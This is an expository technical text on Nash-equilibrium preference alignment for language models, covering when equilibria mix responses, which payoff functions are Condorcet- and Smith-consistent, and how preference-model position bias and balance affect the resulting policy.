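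Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, call the resulting problem "fragile consensus", meaning that a policy can concentrate on a response whose lead is indistinguishable from noise. They change the game so that the opponent chooses both a policy and any preference matrix within a set distance of the estimated one. The first player maximises the worst result over these matrices. In a summarization task, outside language models used as judges preferred the robust policy to an ordinary Nash policy in five of six configurations.

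This protection sacrifices Condorcet consistency. Suppose the estimate for y₁ against y₂ is 51 percent, but the true figure could be between 45 and 57 percent. Without a KL term, the robust policy returns y₁ about 58 percent of the time and y₂ about 42 percent. The ordinary game would always return y₁, which is the Condorcet winner if the true figure is above 50 percent but the response most people like less if it is below.

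## When does the equilibrium spread over several responses?

With the raw payoff, the equilibrium spreads over several responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose a Nash solution always gives one response, y. A Nash solution guarantees a score of 1/2, so no response can beat y, because the model would score below 1/2 against an opponent who always gave that response. If there are no ties, y must then beat every other response, which makes it the Condorcet winner, so every solution is mixed when no such winner exists.

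*Pure Strategy Equilibria in Symmetric Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2011) proves a similar result for all zero-sum games that look the same to both players. Such a game has a pure equilibrium if and only if some option loses to no other. The paper calls games without such an option generalized rock-paper-scissors games.

### A cycle is not enough

If there is no winner, there must be a majority cycle. From any response, we can move to one that beats it, then to one that beats that, and so on. Since the number of responses is finite, we must eventually return to one we have already visited, which completes a cycle.

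But a cycle does not always lead to mixing. In the four-response table from Liu and colleagues, y₁, y₂ and y₃ form a cycle, and y₄ beats all three. Without y₄, the model would give y₁ and y₃ one sixth of the time each and y₂ two thirds of the time. With y₄ available, it always gives y₄. Duersch and colleagues have a similar example, rock-paper-scissors with a fourth move that beats the other three. A cycle leads to mixing only if it is the top group, so that the Smith set has more than one member.

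In a cycle of three responses, each response's probability is proportional to the margin of the contest between the other two, where the margin is the winner's share minus 1/2. Here y₃ beats y₁ by 0.04 and the other two margins are 0.01, so y₂ gets probability two thirds and y₁ and y₃ get one sixth each. Against an opponent who always gives y₁, for example, the model gains 0.04 whenever it gives y₃ and loses 0.01 whenever it gives y₂, so it breaks even only if it gives y₂ four times as often as y₃.

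Strong disagreement among people does not guarantee mixing either. Duersch and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium exists if the options can be placed on a line so that, against any fixed opponent, the payoff rises up to some point and then falls. Suppose responses differ only in length, and each person has a favourite length and likes responses less the further they are from it on either side. The preference matrix then has this form, and without ties the model always gives the median person's favourite, however widely the favourites vary. The films in the earlier example cannot be placed on such a line, because the middle film would be nobody's last choice, whereas each film is the last choice of a third of people.

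### How many responses the mixture contains

If no two different responses tie, a mixed solution contains at least three responses. Suppose it contained only two, y and z, and y beats z. An opponent who always gives y would tie whenever the model gives y and win on average whenever it gives z. The model would score less than 1/2, which a Nash solution never does.

The number of responses is also almost always odd. Write mᵢⱼ = P(yᵢ ≻ yⱼ) − 1/2, and suppose that a solution gives positive probabilities p₁, …, pₖ to exactly k responses. It scores at least 1/2 against each of them. The average of these scores, weighted by the same probabilities, is its score against itself, which is 1/2. So each score must be exactly 1/2, which gives k equations:

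p₁m₁ⱼ + p₂m₂ⱼ + … + pₖmₖⱼ = 0 for j = 1, …, k.

These equations always have the solution in which every p is zero, but probabilities must add up to 1. Another solution exists only if the determinant of the matrix M of margins is zero. This matrix is skew-symmetric, meaning that mⱼᵢ = −mᵢⱼ, so

det M = det Mᵀ = det(−M) = (−1)ᵏ det M.

If k is odd, det M equals its own negative and must be zero. The equations then have a nonzero solution, though its entries need not all be positive. If k is even, nothing forces the determinant to be zero. For k = 4 it is

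(m₁₂m₃₄ − m₁₃m₂₄ + m₁₄m₂₃)²,

which is zero only if the three products happen to cancel. Almost any small change in people's preferences destroys this coincidence, so a mixture of exactly four responses is possible but exceptional.

Brandl (2016), in *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, proves that a unique solution contains an odd number of responses. According to *A Natural Adaptive Process for Collective Decision-Making* (2021), the solution is always unique if the number of voters is odd and each has a strict ranking. The odd-number result holds for every balanced payoff, because subtracting Ψ(1/2) from all entries makes the payoff matrix skew-symmetric. It does not hold for all zero-sum games. Matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, has a unique equilibrium in which each player mixes two options.

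When a cycle has an even number of responses, the equilibrium therefore usually leaves out at least one of them. In another example from Liu and colleagues, y₁ beats y₂, y₂ beats y₃, y₃ beats y₄ and y₄ beats y₁. Also, y₃ beats y₁ and y₂ beats y₄. Each wins by a 2/3 majority. The only equilibrium gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ with probability 1/3 each and never gives y₄, although y₄ is in the cycle and beats y₁.

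For random games, Brandl also calculates how likely the solution is to use a given number of responses. If the margins are, for instance, independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the solution is equally likely to use any set with an odd number of responses. With ten responses available, it uses five of them 49 percent of the time, three or seven 47 percent of the time, and one or nine 4 percent of the time. These figures are not a forecast for language models, because real preferences are more orderly. Some responses are better than others, and each person's comparisons are related.

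The number of responses can also give a misleading impression of how far the probability spreads. An example from Zhou (2026), in *Equilibrium Fluctuations and Exact Ties in Random Matrix Games*, translates into the following preferences:

| P(y ≻ y') | y' = y₁ | y' = y₂ | y' = y₃ | y' = y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = y₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| y = y₂ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| y = y₃ | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
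| y = y₄ | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Because y₁ and y₂ tie, any mixture of just these two that gives y₁ between one third and two thirds of the time is a solution. If 51 percent of people prefer y₁ to y₂ instead, the only solution gives y₁ 64.5 percent of the time, y₂ 32.3 percent and y₃ 3.2 percent. This mixture contains three responses, but it is almost the same as the earlier one that gives y₁ two thirds of the time and y₂ one third.

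In large games, too, the mixture is less spread out than the number of responses in it suggests. Zhou studies zero-sum games with n options per player and independent random payoffs, without the symmetry of NLHF. At equilibrium, each player uses about n/2 options, but so unevenly that the mixture is only as spread out as an equal choice among n/π options, a little under a third of the total.

Very small mixtures can also come close to an equilibrium. *Approximately Dominating Sets in Elections* (2025) uses the majority margin as the payoff. For any tolerance ε, some mixture of at most a constant times 1/ε² candidates guarantees a margin of at least −ε, however many candidates there are. A language model therefore needs only a limited number of responses to a prompt to be nearly unbeatable, even though it can produce an enormous number.

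### Losses must not outweigh wins

With payoffs other than the raw one, the model can settle on a single response even if there is no Condorcet winner. Shi and colleagues determine when this can happen for payoffs that are Condorcet consistent and continuous at 1/2. Continuity means that very narrow wins and losses pay almost the same as a tie. For such a payoff, every solution is mixed in the absence of a winner if and only if

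Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) ≥ 2Ψ(1/2) for every t.

For t above 1/2, this can be rewritten as

Ψ(t) − Ψ(1/2) ≥ Ψ(1/2) − Ψ(1−t).

The left side is how much a win adds to the payoff compared with a tie, and the right side is how much a loss by the same margin subtracts. The win must add at least as much as the loss subtracts. Balanced payoffs, such as the raw one, satisfy this with equality. The square payoff also satisfies it, since its wins add more than its losses subtract.

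To see why the condition is enough, suppose there is no winner but the first player always gives y at some equilibrium. Let π' be the opponent's policy and V the first player's payoff in that equilibrium.

If the first player copies π', each pair of different responses occurs equally often in both orders, so its average payoff is (Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t))/2, which is at least Ψ(1/2). Identical responses have a payoff of Ψ(1/2). Copying π' therefore gives an average payoff of at least Ψ(1/2). The first player cannot get more than V by changing policy, so V ≥ Ψ(1/2).

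On the other hand, y is not a Condorcet winner, so some response z beats it. If the opponent switched to z, the first player would receive the payoff for a loss, which is less than Ψ(1/2). The opponent cannot gain by switching, so V is at most this payoff, and therefore V < Ψ(1/2). The two conclusions contradict each other, so the first player's policy must be mixed.

### How a game can settle on the least popular response

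The loss-only payoff, Ψ(t) = min(t, 1/2), violates the condition because a win adds nothing. To see the effect, take the three equal groups from the film example and add a musical, y₄. In each group, 51 percent of people rank the musical last and 49 percent rank it first. The comedy, the thriller and the documentary still beat each other in a cycle with majorities of 2/3, and each beats the musical with 51 percent. The first player's payoffs are:

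| Loss-only payoff | Opponent gives y₁ | Opponent gives y₂ | Opponent gives y₃ | Opponent gives y₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First player gives y₁ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| First player gives y₂ | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First player gives y₃ | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| First player gives y₄ | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.5 |

A model that always recommends the musical earns at least 0.49 against any opponent. Suppose the opponent recommends the comedy, the thriller and the documentary a third of the time each. Each of those three then earns (0.5 + 0.5 + 0.333)/3 = 0.444, while the musical earns 0.49. Any policy that sometimes recommends one of the three therefore earns less than 0.49 against this opponent. The only solution is to always recommend the musical, even though it loses to every other film.

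Voting theorists call a response that loses to all others a Condorcet loser. The loss-only payoff always returns a Condorcet winner when there is one, but in this example it always returns the Condorcet loser, the musical. The musical does have some support, since it is the first choice of 49 percent of people and each of the others is the first choice of only 17 percent. But the game uses only pairwise preferences, so it would return the musical for any population with the same ones.

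The musical is the safest choice for a player who cares more about losses than wins. It loses only narrowly to the other three films, while each of those loses badly to one rival and gets no credit for beating another. Such a player is risk-averse, preferring a nearly certain 0.49 to an equal chance of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, which averages 0.5. The same happens with the logarithmic payoff, Ψ(t) = log t, which is strictly increasing and so gives credit for every win. The following table compares four payoffs for this population.

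| Payoff | Musical's guaranteed payoff | Average payoff of each other film against an equal mix of the three | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw: t | 0.490 | 0.500 | a third each for y₁, y₂, y₃ |
| Square: t² | 0.240 | 0.269 | a mixture of y₁, y₂ and y₃ |
| Loss-only: min(t, 1/2) | 0.490 | 0.444 | always y₄ |
| Logarithm: log t | −0.713 | −0.732 | always y₄ |

Under the first two payoffs, the player never recommends the musical, despite its 49 percent support. Logarithms of probabilities are common in machine learning, so a designer might well choose the fourth payoff without intending to make the player risk-averse. The fourth payoff, like the log-odds payoff, needs a cap.

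The general proof that the condition is necessary uses the same four responses. Let t be the majority in each contest of the cycle, and let s be the share of people who prefer y₄ to each of the others, with s slightly below 1/2. Always giving y₄ guarantees Ψ(s). An opponent who mixes the other three equally holds each of them to

(Ψ(1/2) + Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t))/3.

If this average is no greater than Ψ(s), always giving y₄ is a solution. A payoff that always leads to mixing must therefore keep the average above Ψ(s) for every s below 1/2. Since Ψ is continuous, Ψ(s) approaches Ψ(1/2) as s approaches 1/2, so the average must be at least Ψ(1/2). Multiplying by 3 and subtracting Ψ(1/2) gives the condition.

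A slight imbalance between gains and losses can matter if y₄, the musical, is close enough to a tie with the other films. Suppose losses count in full but the gain from each win is 10 percent smaller than under the raw payoff, so a win at 2/3 pays 0.65 instead of 0.667. Each film in the cycle then averages 0.494 against an opponent who mixes those films equally. If 49.5 percent of people rank the musical first and the rest rank it last, it pays at least 0.495 against any opponent, and the model always recommends it. A preference model can cause the same problem if it outputs 0.65 for a true preference of 2/3 and 0.333 when it sees the two films in the opposite order, because the two outputs add up to 0.983 instead of 1.

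### Payoffs that jump at a tie

The condition is no longer necessary if the payoff jumps at 1/2. The ordinary step payoff is balanced, so it still satisfies the condition. But suppose the payoff is 1/2 for a win or a tie and 0 for a loss. A win is then no better than a tie, while a loss is 1/2 worse, so the condition fails. Shi and colleagues show that every solution is still mixed when there is no Condorcet winner. Their result covers all step payoffs that have one value for every win and another for every loss, provided that the payoff for a tie is higher than for a loss and no higher than for a win.

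If there is no winner, every response loses to some other response, so always giving the same one guarantees only the payoff for a loss, the lowest in the game. The first player can do better by copying the opponent's policy, because the two players then sometimes give the same response and tie, which raises the average payoff above the payoff for a loss. A policy that always gives one response therefore cannot be a solution.

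With the musical in the choice set, this lopsided step payoff gives the same result as the raw payoff. Always recommending the musical guarantees 0. The musical loses to every other response by only a little, but this gives it no advantage because losing with 49 percent gives the same payoff as losing with 10 percent. Recommending each of the other three a third of the time guarantees 1/3, and this mixture is the only solution.

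A continuous approximation of the jump brings the problem back, but only for responses very close to a tie. Suppose the payoff is 0 up to a share of 49.9 percent, rises linearly to 1/2 at 50 percent, and stays at 1/2 above that. A musical that 49 percent rank first still guarantees a payoff of 0, and the model never recommends it. If 49.97 percent rank it first and everyone else ranks it last, it guarantees 0.35. The model then always recommends it, because the other three earn only 1/3 against an equal mixture of themselves.

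## Which payoffs keep the model inside the Smith set?

A mixed solution can still include responses that it should leave out. The square payoff always leads to mixing when there is no Condorcet winner, but it sometimes gives probability to responses that every member of the Smith set beats. Only a balanced payoff rules this out. Shi and colleagues prove that if Ψ is continuous at 1/2, the game is Smith consistent if and only if

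- Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t, and
- Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2.

The first condition is that the payoff is balanced, and the second is that even the narrowest loss has a lower payoff than a tie. Together they imply that every win has a higher payoff than a tie. The raw payoff satisfies both conditions, and Liu and colleagues had already proved that it is Smith consistent.

Smith consistency also implies mixing, because it requires a balanced payoff, which meets the mixing condition with equality. If the Smith set has more than one member, there is no Condorcet winner, so every solution gives positive probability to at least two members of the set. A solution need not use all of them, as in the earlier cycle of four, where one response went unused.

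### Why balance is enough

With a balanced payoff, if y earns 0.2 more against y' than a tie would, then y' earns 0.2 less against y than a tie would. The second player receives the negative of the first player's payoff, so answering y against y' earns either player 0.2 more than a tie, and the two players are interchangeable.

This fixes the value of the game, V, which is the first player's average payoff at equilibrium. When a policy plays against itself, its gains and losses now cancel, so its average payoff is exactly Ψ(1/2). The first player can guarantee at least Ψ(1/2) by copying the opponent's policy, and the opponent can hold the first player to at most Ψ(1/2) by doing the same, so V = Ψ(1/2). A Nash solution must therefore have an average payoff of at least Ψ(1/2) against every opponent.

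Suppose a Nash solution gives a response inside the Smith set with probability a and one outside it with probability 1 − a. If a = 0, an opponent who gives any member of the Smith set wins every time, so the solution earns less than Ψ(1/2), which is impossible.

If a is between 0 and 1, let the opponent copy only the inside part of the solution, by drawing from it again and again until the response is in the Smith set. There are two possibilities for the first player's own response:

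- With probability a, it is inside the Smith set. Both players' responses then follow the same distribution, so the average payoff is Ψ(1/2).
- With probability 1 − a, it is outside. It then loses to whatever the opponent gives, and the average payoff is some number L below Ψ(1/2).

The overall average is a·Ψ(1/2) + (1 − a)·L, which is less than Ψ(1/2). This again contradicts the value of the game, so a must be 1.

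This half of the theorem does not need continuity. It therefore also covers the ordinary step payoff, which is balanced but jumps at 1/2.

### Two cycles of films

If wins add more than losses subtract, the model can leave the Smith set. Suppose the model can recommend three top films (the comedy, the thriller and the documentary) or three bottom films (a western, a romance and a horror film). The top films form a cycle with majorities of 2/3, as before, and the bottom films form a second cycle with the same majorities. Whatever their rankings within each cycle, 51 percent of people prefer every top film to every bottom film, and the other 49 percent have the opposite preference. The Smith set therefore contains only the top films.

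Suppose the payoff is three times the margin for a win and minus the margin for a loss, where the margin is the distance of the preference probability from 1/2. The payoff is 0.5 for a win at 2/3, −0.167 for a loss at 1/3, and 0 for a tie. A top film has a payoff of 0.03 against a bottom film, and the bottom film has a payoff of −0.01.

The three films in a cycle are in symmetric positions, so each player can recommend them equally often. The only remaining choice is how often to use each cycle. If both players use the same cycle, the first player ties, wins and loses equally often and earns (0 + 0.5 − 0.167)/3 = 0.111 on average. The game with six responses reduces to a game with two:

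| First player's average payoff | Opponent uses top films | Opponent uses bottom films |
|---|---|---|
| First player uses top films | 0.111 | 0.030 |
| First player uses bottom films | −0.010 | 0.111 |

Let p be the probability that the first player recommends a top film. The worst-case payoff is highest when both columns give the same average:

0.111p − 0.010(1 − p) = 0.030p + 0.111(1 − p).

This gives p = 0.599. The model recommends each top film about 20 percent of the time and each bottom film about 13 percent, so 40 percent of its recommendations come from outside the Smith set. This mixture guarantees a payoff of 0.063. A model that recommended only top films could guarantee just 0.03, because the opponent would always answer with a bottom film.

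The first player benefits when both players use the same cycle, because a win there adds more to its payoff than a loss subtracts. So the first player tries to match the opponent's choice of cycle, and the opponent tries to avoid a match, as in matching pennies. The 51 percent majority for the top films has little influence by comparison.

If losses outweigh wins, the roles reverse, and the first player tries to avoid the opponent's cycle. The next table gives the result for several payoffs.

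| Payoff | Both use the same cycle | Top film against bottom film | Bottom film against top film | Probability of a top film |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw: t | 0.500 | 0.510 | 0.490 | 100% |
| Log-odds: log(t/(1−t)) | 0 | 0.040 | −0.040 | 100% |
| Square: t² | 0.269 | 0.260 | 0.240 | 77% |
| Triple wins | 0.111 | 0.030 | −0.010 | 60% |
| Loss-only: min(t, 1/2) | 0.444 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 45% |
| Logarithm: log t | −0.732 | −0.673 | −0.713 | 24% |

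Under the raw and log-odds payoffs, when both players use the same cycle, the payoff is the same as for a tie. Neither player has a reason to seek or avoid a match, so the 51 percent majority decides the result. Under the logarithmic payoff, the opponent mostly uses the top films, and the model avoids them, recommending the less popular films three times out of four.

This does less harm when the responses outside the Smith set lose clearly. If wins count triple, the bottom films drop out once the top films beat them with a majority of about 54 percent or more, so the model recommends only those bottom films that lose narrowly. A smaller imbalance reduces the problem but does not remove it. If wins count only 10 percent more than losses, the bottom films still appear when the majority against them is below 50.5 percent.

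This failure cannot happen with only one film outside the Smith set. Two players who both recommend that film can only tie, so the first player gains nothing by matching the opponent there. This is why the model never recommended the musical under the square payoff in the earlier example. Two such films can be enough, even though they cannot form a cycle. Suppose the comedy, the thriller and the documentary each beat the western with 60 percent and the romance with 51 percent, and the western beats the romance with 2/3. With triple wins, the model recommends the western about 12 percent of the time.

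### Why balance is necessary

Shi and colleagues use the same arrangement of six responses for the general proof. Let t be the majority inside each cycle and s the majority with which each top response beats each bottom one. The bottom responses receive positive probability whenever

(Ψ(1/2) + Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t))/3 > Ψ(s).

A Smith-consistent payoff must therefore keep the left side at or below Ψ(s) for every s above 1/2. As s approaches 1/2, continuity makes Ψ(s) approach Ψ(1/2), so the left side can be at most Ψ(1/2). Multiplying by 3 and subtracting Ψ(1/2) gives

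Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) ≤ 2Ψ(1/2).

The musical lies outside the Smith set, but by the earlier argument the game can settle on it whenever Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) is below 2Ψ(1/2) for some t. A Smith-consistent payoff must therefore keep this sum at or above 2Ψ(1/2) for every t. Combined with the previous inequality, this means the sum must equal 2Ψ(1/2). The payoff must also meet the condition on losses from Condorcet consistency, because a Condorcet winner is a Smith set with one member.

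### An unbalanced payoff that still works

The proof of necessity relies on the payoff for a win being close to zero when the margin is narrow enough, so it does not apply to a payoff that jumps at 1/2. For example, a payoff could assign 3 to every win, 0 to every tie and −1 to every loss, whatever the margin. This payoff is far from balanced, but Shi and colleagues show that it is Smith consistent, as is any payoff with one value for all wins, a lower value for ties and an even lower value for all losses.

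In the example with two cycles, the first player now earns 0.667 on average when both players use the same cycle. A top film earns 3 against a bottom film, and a bottom film earns −1 against a top film. The top films earn more whichever cycle the opponent uses, so the model recommends only top films.

The general argument moves probability from outside the Smith set to inside it. Suppose that a solution gives some probability to outside responses, and that the opponent sometimes gives z, a member of the Smith set. Let the first player give z instead of every outside response:

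- If the opponent gives an outside response, z wins and earns the highest payoff there is.
- If the opponent gives a member of the Smith set, the outside response would have lost and earned the lowest payoff, so z cannot do worse.
- If the opponent gives z itself, the first player now ties instead of losing.

The change never hurts and sometimes helps, so the original policy was not a solution. This argument requires an opponent who sometimes chooses from the Smith set, as the opponent does at equilibrium. If the opponent never did, the first player could win every time by playing a member of the set, and the opponent could prevent that by choosing from the set at random.

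### How to build a balanced payoff

Shi and colleagues give a simple recipe. Choose any value for a tie and any lower values for shares below 1/2, and then set

Ψ(t) = 2Ψ(1/2) − Ψ(1−t) for t above 1/2.

With a balanced payoff, a win is as far above a tie as the matching loss is below it. The payoffs for losses need not follow any order, so a narrow loss can have a lower payoff than a heavy one. One balanced payoff is the cube of the majority margin, (2t − 1)³, which Brandl and colleagues use as an example of a rule that differs from the ordinary maximal lottery. All balanced payoffs keep the model inside the Smith set, but different ones can give its members different probabilities.

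A designer can also balance an unbalanced payoff by subtracting its mirror image, which gives Ψ(t) − Ψ(1−t). Swapping t and 1 − t changes the sign of this result, so it is always balanced. If the original payoff is Condorcet consistent, a loss still has a lower payoff than a tie. The square payoff becomes t² − (1−t)² = 2t − 1, which is the raw payoff on a different scale. The triple-win and loss-only payoffs also become multiples of the raw payoff's margin. The logarithmic payoff becomes log t − log(1−t), which is the log-odds payoff.

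### Log-odds as an extension of RLHF

Under the BTL model, the log-odds are a difference between two scores, so the log-odds game has the same solution as RLHF without a KL term. The log-odds payoff is also defined when the BTL model does not hold, including when preferences form cycles, as long as no pairwise preference is unanimous. It is Smith consistent in all these cases. Shi and colleagues therefore describe the log-odds game as a natural generalisation of RLHF.

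Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, show what the game adds by splitting the log-odds into a difference between two scores and a cyclic part. For a finite set of responses, a response's score is its average log-odds against all the responses, counting zero against itself. The cyclic part is what the score differences leave unexplained, and it averages to zero for each response.

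Suppose 40 percent of people rank three films in the order comedy, thriller, documentary, another 40 percent rank them documentary, comedy, thriller, and 20 percent rank them thriller, documentary, comedy. The scores are 0.327 for the comedy, 0 for the documentary and −0.327 for the thriller.

| Comparison | Share | Log-odds | Score difference | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy over thriller | 80% | 1.386 | 0.654 | 0.732 |
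| Thriller over documentary | 60% | 0.405 | −0.327 | 0.732 |
| Documentary over comedy | 60% | 0.405 | −0.327 | 0.732 |

RLHF cannot represent the last column. If annotators compare all pairs equally often, it fits slightly different scores, 0.27, 0 and −0.27, in the same order. With a small τ, it recommends the comedy almost every time, although 60 percent of people prefer the documentary to it. The log-odds game recommends the documentary about 63 percent of the time and each of the other two about 18 percent.

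If the cyclic part were zero, the game's equilibrium would be to always recommend the comedy, as RLHF does. The same would be true with a smaller cyclic part, as long as the comedy's lead of 0.327 over the documentary was larger than it, because the comedy would then be the Condorcet winner.

The log-odds payoff needs a cap, which must be the same size for wins and losses. Limiting the payoff to between −5 and 5, for example, keeps it balanced. If only losses were capped, large wins would count for more than equally large losses, and capping only wins would do the reverse.

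### What balance demands of a preference model

A preference model is balanced if its two outputs for a pair, one for each order, add up to 1. Shi and colleagues point out that several models in use, including the one by Munos and colleagues, do not guarantee this. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) draws the same practical lesson from their theorem.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) attributes the problem to these models reading the two responses one after the other in a single text. A language model treats earlier and later text differently. Developers shuffle the order during training, but the outputs remain highly asymmetric.

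A small position bias in the preference model can have a large effect on the solution. Suppose that 51 percent of people prefer y₁ to y₂, and that the model adds 0.02 to the true share for whichever response comes first. If it also adds 0.02 when the responses are identical, every payoff rises by the same amount and the solution stays the same. But if the developer fixes the output for identical responses at 1/2, the model gives 0.53 for y₁ against y₂, 0.51 for y₂ against y₁, and 0.5 for either against itself. The first player now gains by differing from the opponent, and in the solution it plays y₁, the Condorcet winner, only 25 percent of the time.

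The developer can correct this by querying the model in both orders and averaging the output for y₁ against y₂ with 1 minus the output for y₂ against y₁. Here the average is (0.53 + 0.49)/2 = 0.51, the true share. The correction balances any preference model, but it doubles the number of queries.

Once the outputs are balanced, the model only has to predict the majorities between the Smith set and the other responses correctly. In the six-film example, it could reverse every majority inside both cycles, and the policy would still recommend only top films as long as the model gets the nine comparisons between top and bottom films right.

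Zhang and colleagues build balance into the model. Their network turns each response into a list of numbers, then combines two lists into the log-odds that one response is preferred to the other, using a formula that changes sign when the responses are swapped. On four artificial datasets with cyclic preferences, this model predicted every comparison correctly, while a BTL reward model got between 50 and 63 percent right. The test comparisons were new but came from the same dataset as the training comparisons.

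They also trained language models on these log-odds instead of on win rates, with mixed results. With a small preference model, the final policy's win rate against GPT-4-turbo, with GPT-4-turbo as the judge, was 48.3 percent after training on log-odds and 45.6 percent after training on win rates. With a larger preference model, the two were almost equal, at 41.5 and 41.6 percent.

A balanced design can still fail to represent the majorities that matter. Huang and colleagues prove that, for any fixed list length, there is some cycle that this kind of model cannot represent together with a response that beats every member of it. If people's preferences contain such a cycle and such a response, the Smith set is that one response, but the model must get at least one of the majorities wrong. Their own design avoids this by adding a separate score for each response, and a high enough score can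 put a response ahead of the whole cycle.

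## If many payoffs pass the tests, how do their answers differ?

Balanced payoffs that score every loss below a tie all pass the tests, so they can disagree only when the responses at the top form a cycle, and then only about how often the model gives each of them. The following population shows how large the disagreement can be:

| Share of people | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 20% | y₁, y₂, y₃ |
| 40% | y₂, y₃, y₁ |
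| 35% | y₃, y₁, y₂ |
| 5% | y₃, y₂, y₁ |

Here 55 percent prefer y₁ to y₂, 60 percent prefer y₂ to y₃, and 80 percent prefer y₃ to y₁. The next table gives the Nash solution under four balanced payoffs. Its last column gives the win rate of the single response that does best against the mixture.

| Payoff | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Best win rate against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 22% | 67% | 11% | 50.0% |
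| Log-odds | 20% | 70% | 10% | 50.5% |
| Step | 33% | 33% | 33% | 56.7% |
| Cube of the margin | 4% | 96% | 0.4% | 54.7% |

### Each weight comes from the contest between the other two

The earlier rule for three-way cycles made each response's probability proportional to the margin between the other two. The rule holds for every balanced payoff if we replace the margin with the winner's gain over a tie. Let a be this gain when y₁ beats y₂, b when y₂ beats y₃, and c when y₃ beats y₁. Because the payoff is balanced, the loser of each contest loses as much as the winner gains.

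Against an opponent who always gives y₁, the model gains c when it gives y₃ and loses a when it gives y₂. It must at least break even, so p₃c ≥ p₂a. The same reasoning for y₂ and y₃ gives p₁a ≥ p₃b and p₂b ≥ p₁c. Chaining the three conditions gives

p₃ ≥ p₂·a/c ≥ p₁·a/b ≥ p₃,

so all of them hold with equality, and

p₁ : p₂ : p₃ = b : c : a.

With the raw payoff, the gains a, b and c are 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, so the model gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ in the ratio 10 : 30 : 5. It gives y₂ most often because y₂ is not part of the 80 percent contest between y₁ and y₃. Against an opponent who always gives y₃, the model loses 0.30 when it gives y₁ and gains 0.10 when it gives y₂, so it must give y₂ three times as often as y₁ to break even.

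The mixture depends only on the ratios of the gains. A payoff that grows steeply with the margin, such as the cube, puts almost all the probability on y₂, while the step payoff gives every win the same value and so splits the probability equally. The log-odds payoff gives a mixture close to the raw payoff's because it is almost proportional to the margin when a contest is close. At 80 percent it is 16 percent larger than a proportional payoff would be, and at 99 percent it is 2.3 times as large.

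If everyone has a consistent ranking, the raw and log-odds payoffs give similar answers in a cycle of three, even when one contest is very lopsided. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three majorities, so the three majority shares add up to at most 200 percent. If one share is 90 percent, the other two average at most 55 percent. The raw payoff then gives y₂ a probability of 80 percent, and the log-odds payoff gives it 85 percent. For populations of this kind, the two payoffs' probabilities for any response differ by less than five percentage points.

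With more responses, the payoff can also determine which responses the model gives at all. *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes* (Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, 2018) cites an example by Dutta and Laslier in which the raw and step mixtures have no response in common. Its simulations of millions of electorates produced only a handful of such cases.

### Merging two groups of people

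Voting theory gives a reason to choose the raw payoff. Brandl and colleagues prove that, given some technical requirements such as continuity, the ordinary maximal lottery, which is the raw game's solution, is the only rule that satisfies two consistency conditions. One concerns merging groups of people, and the other similar responses.

The condition on groups, population-consistency, requires that if two separate groups would each choose the same policy, their union must choose it too. The raw payoff satisfies this condition because the union's pairwise preferences are a weighted average of the two groups' preferences. If no response beats a policy in either group, none beats it in the union.

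The log-odds payoff violates this condition because the log-odds of an average are not the average of the log-odds. For example, suppose a second group, as large as the first, has majorities of 52.5, 55.1 and 66.7 percent in the same three contests. Its log-odds are all half those of the first group, so both groups have the same log-odds solution, with y₂ at 69.6 percent. In the merged population, y₂ gets 69.0 percent, a difference that a developer would hardly notice.

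The cube of the margin violates the condition only when there are at least four responses, so the theorem needs at least four to single out the raw payoff. With three responses, two groups that have the same mixture must have margins in the same ratio, and merging the groups keeps that ratio.

### Copies and near-copies

The condition on similar responses is called composition-consistency. Two responses are copies if every person ranks them next to each other, so they do equally well against every other response. Adding a copy must not change the probability of any non-copy, and the copies must split their combined probability as they would if they were the only options.

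Every balanced payoff meets this condition. Suppose we add a copy of y₂ that most people like slightly less, and we keep the old solution, giving the copy no probability. This mixture does as well as before against each of the old responses. Against the copy, it does as well as it did against y₂, except that y₂ now wins where it used to tie with itself. No response beats the mixture, so it is still a solution. Robustness to copies is an advantage of the game over RLHF, but it is therefore no reason to prefer one balanced payoff to another.

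Real paraphrases differ slightly from the original. In the 20/40/35/5 population, let y₂′ be a rewording of y₂ that gets 46 percent against y₁ instead of 45, and 59 percent against y₃ instead of 60. Suppose 51 percent prefer y₂ to y₂′. The raw mixture of 22, 67 and 11 percent still beats y₂′ on average, so the solution does not change.

When a contest is almost even, a rewording can switch the model's answer entirely. If 50.1 percent of people prefer y₁ to y₂, the model always gives y₁. If a reworded y₂ wins over another 0.2 percent of people, it beats y₁ with 50.1 percent, and if it also beats the original y₂, the model always gives the reworded version. This explains the warning by Halpern and colleagues about near-copies. The switch occurs under every balanced payoff, because each must return the Condorcet winner.

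### When everyone would prefer another mixture

A policy is inefficient if another policy would be better for some people and worse for nobody. The raw payoff never produces an inefficient policy, and *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) gives a short argument for this. A person prefers policy q to policy π if, when one response is drawn from each, they are more likely to prefer the one from q. If some people preferred q to a Nash solution π and nobody preferred π to q, then q would beat π on average over the population. But no policy beats a Nash solution of the raw game, so no such q exists.

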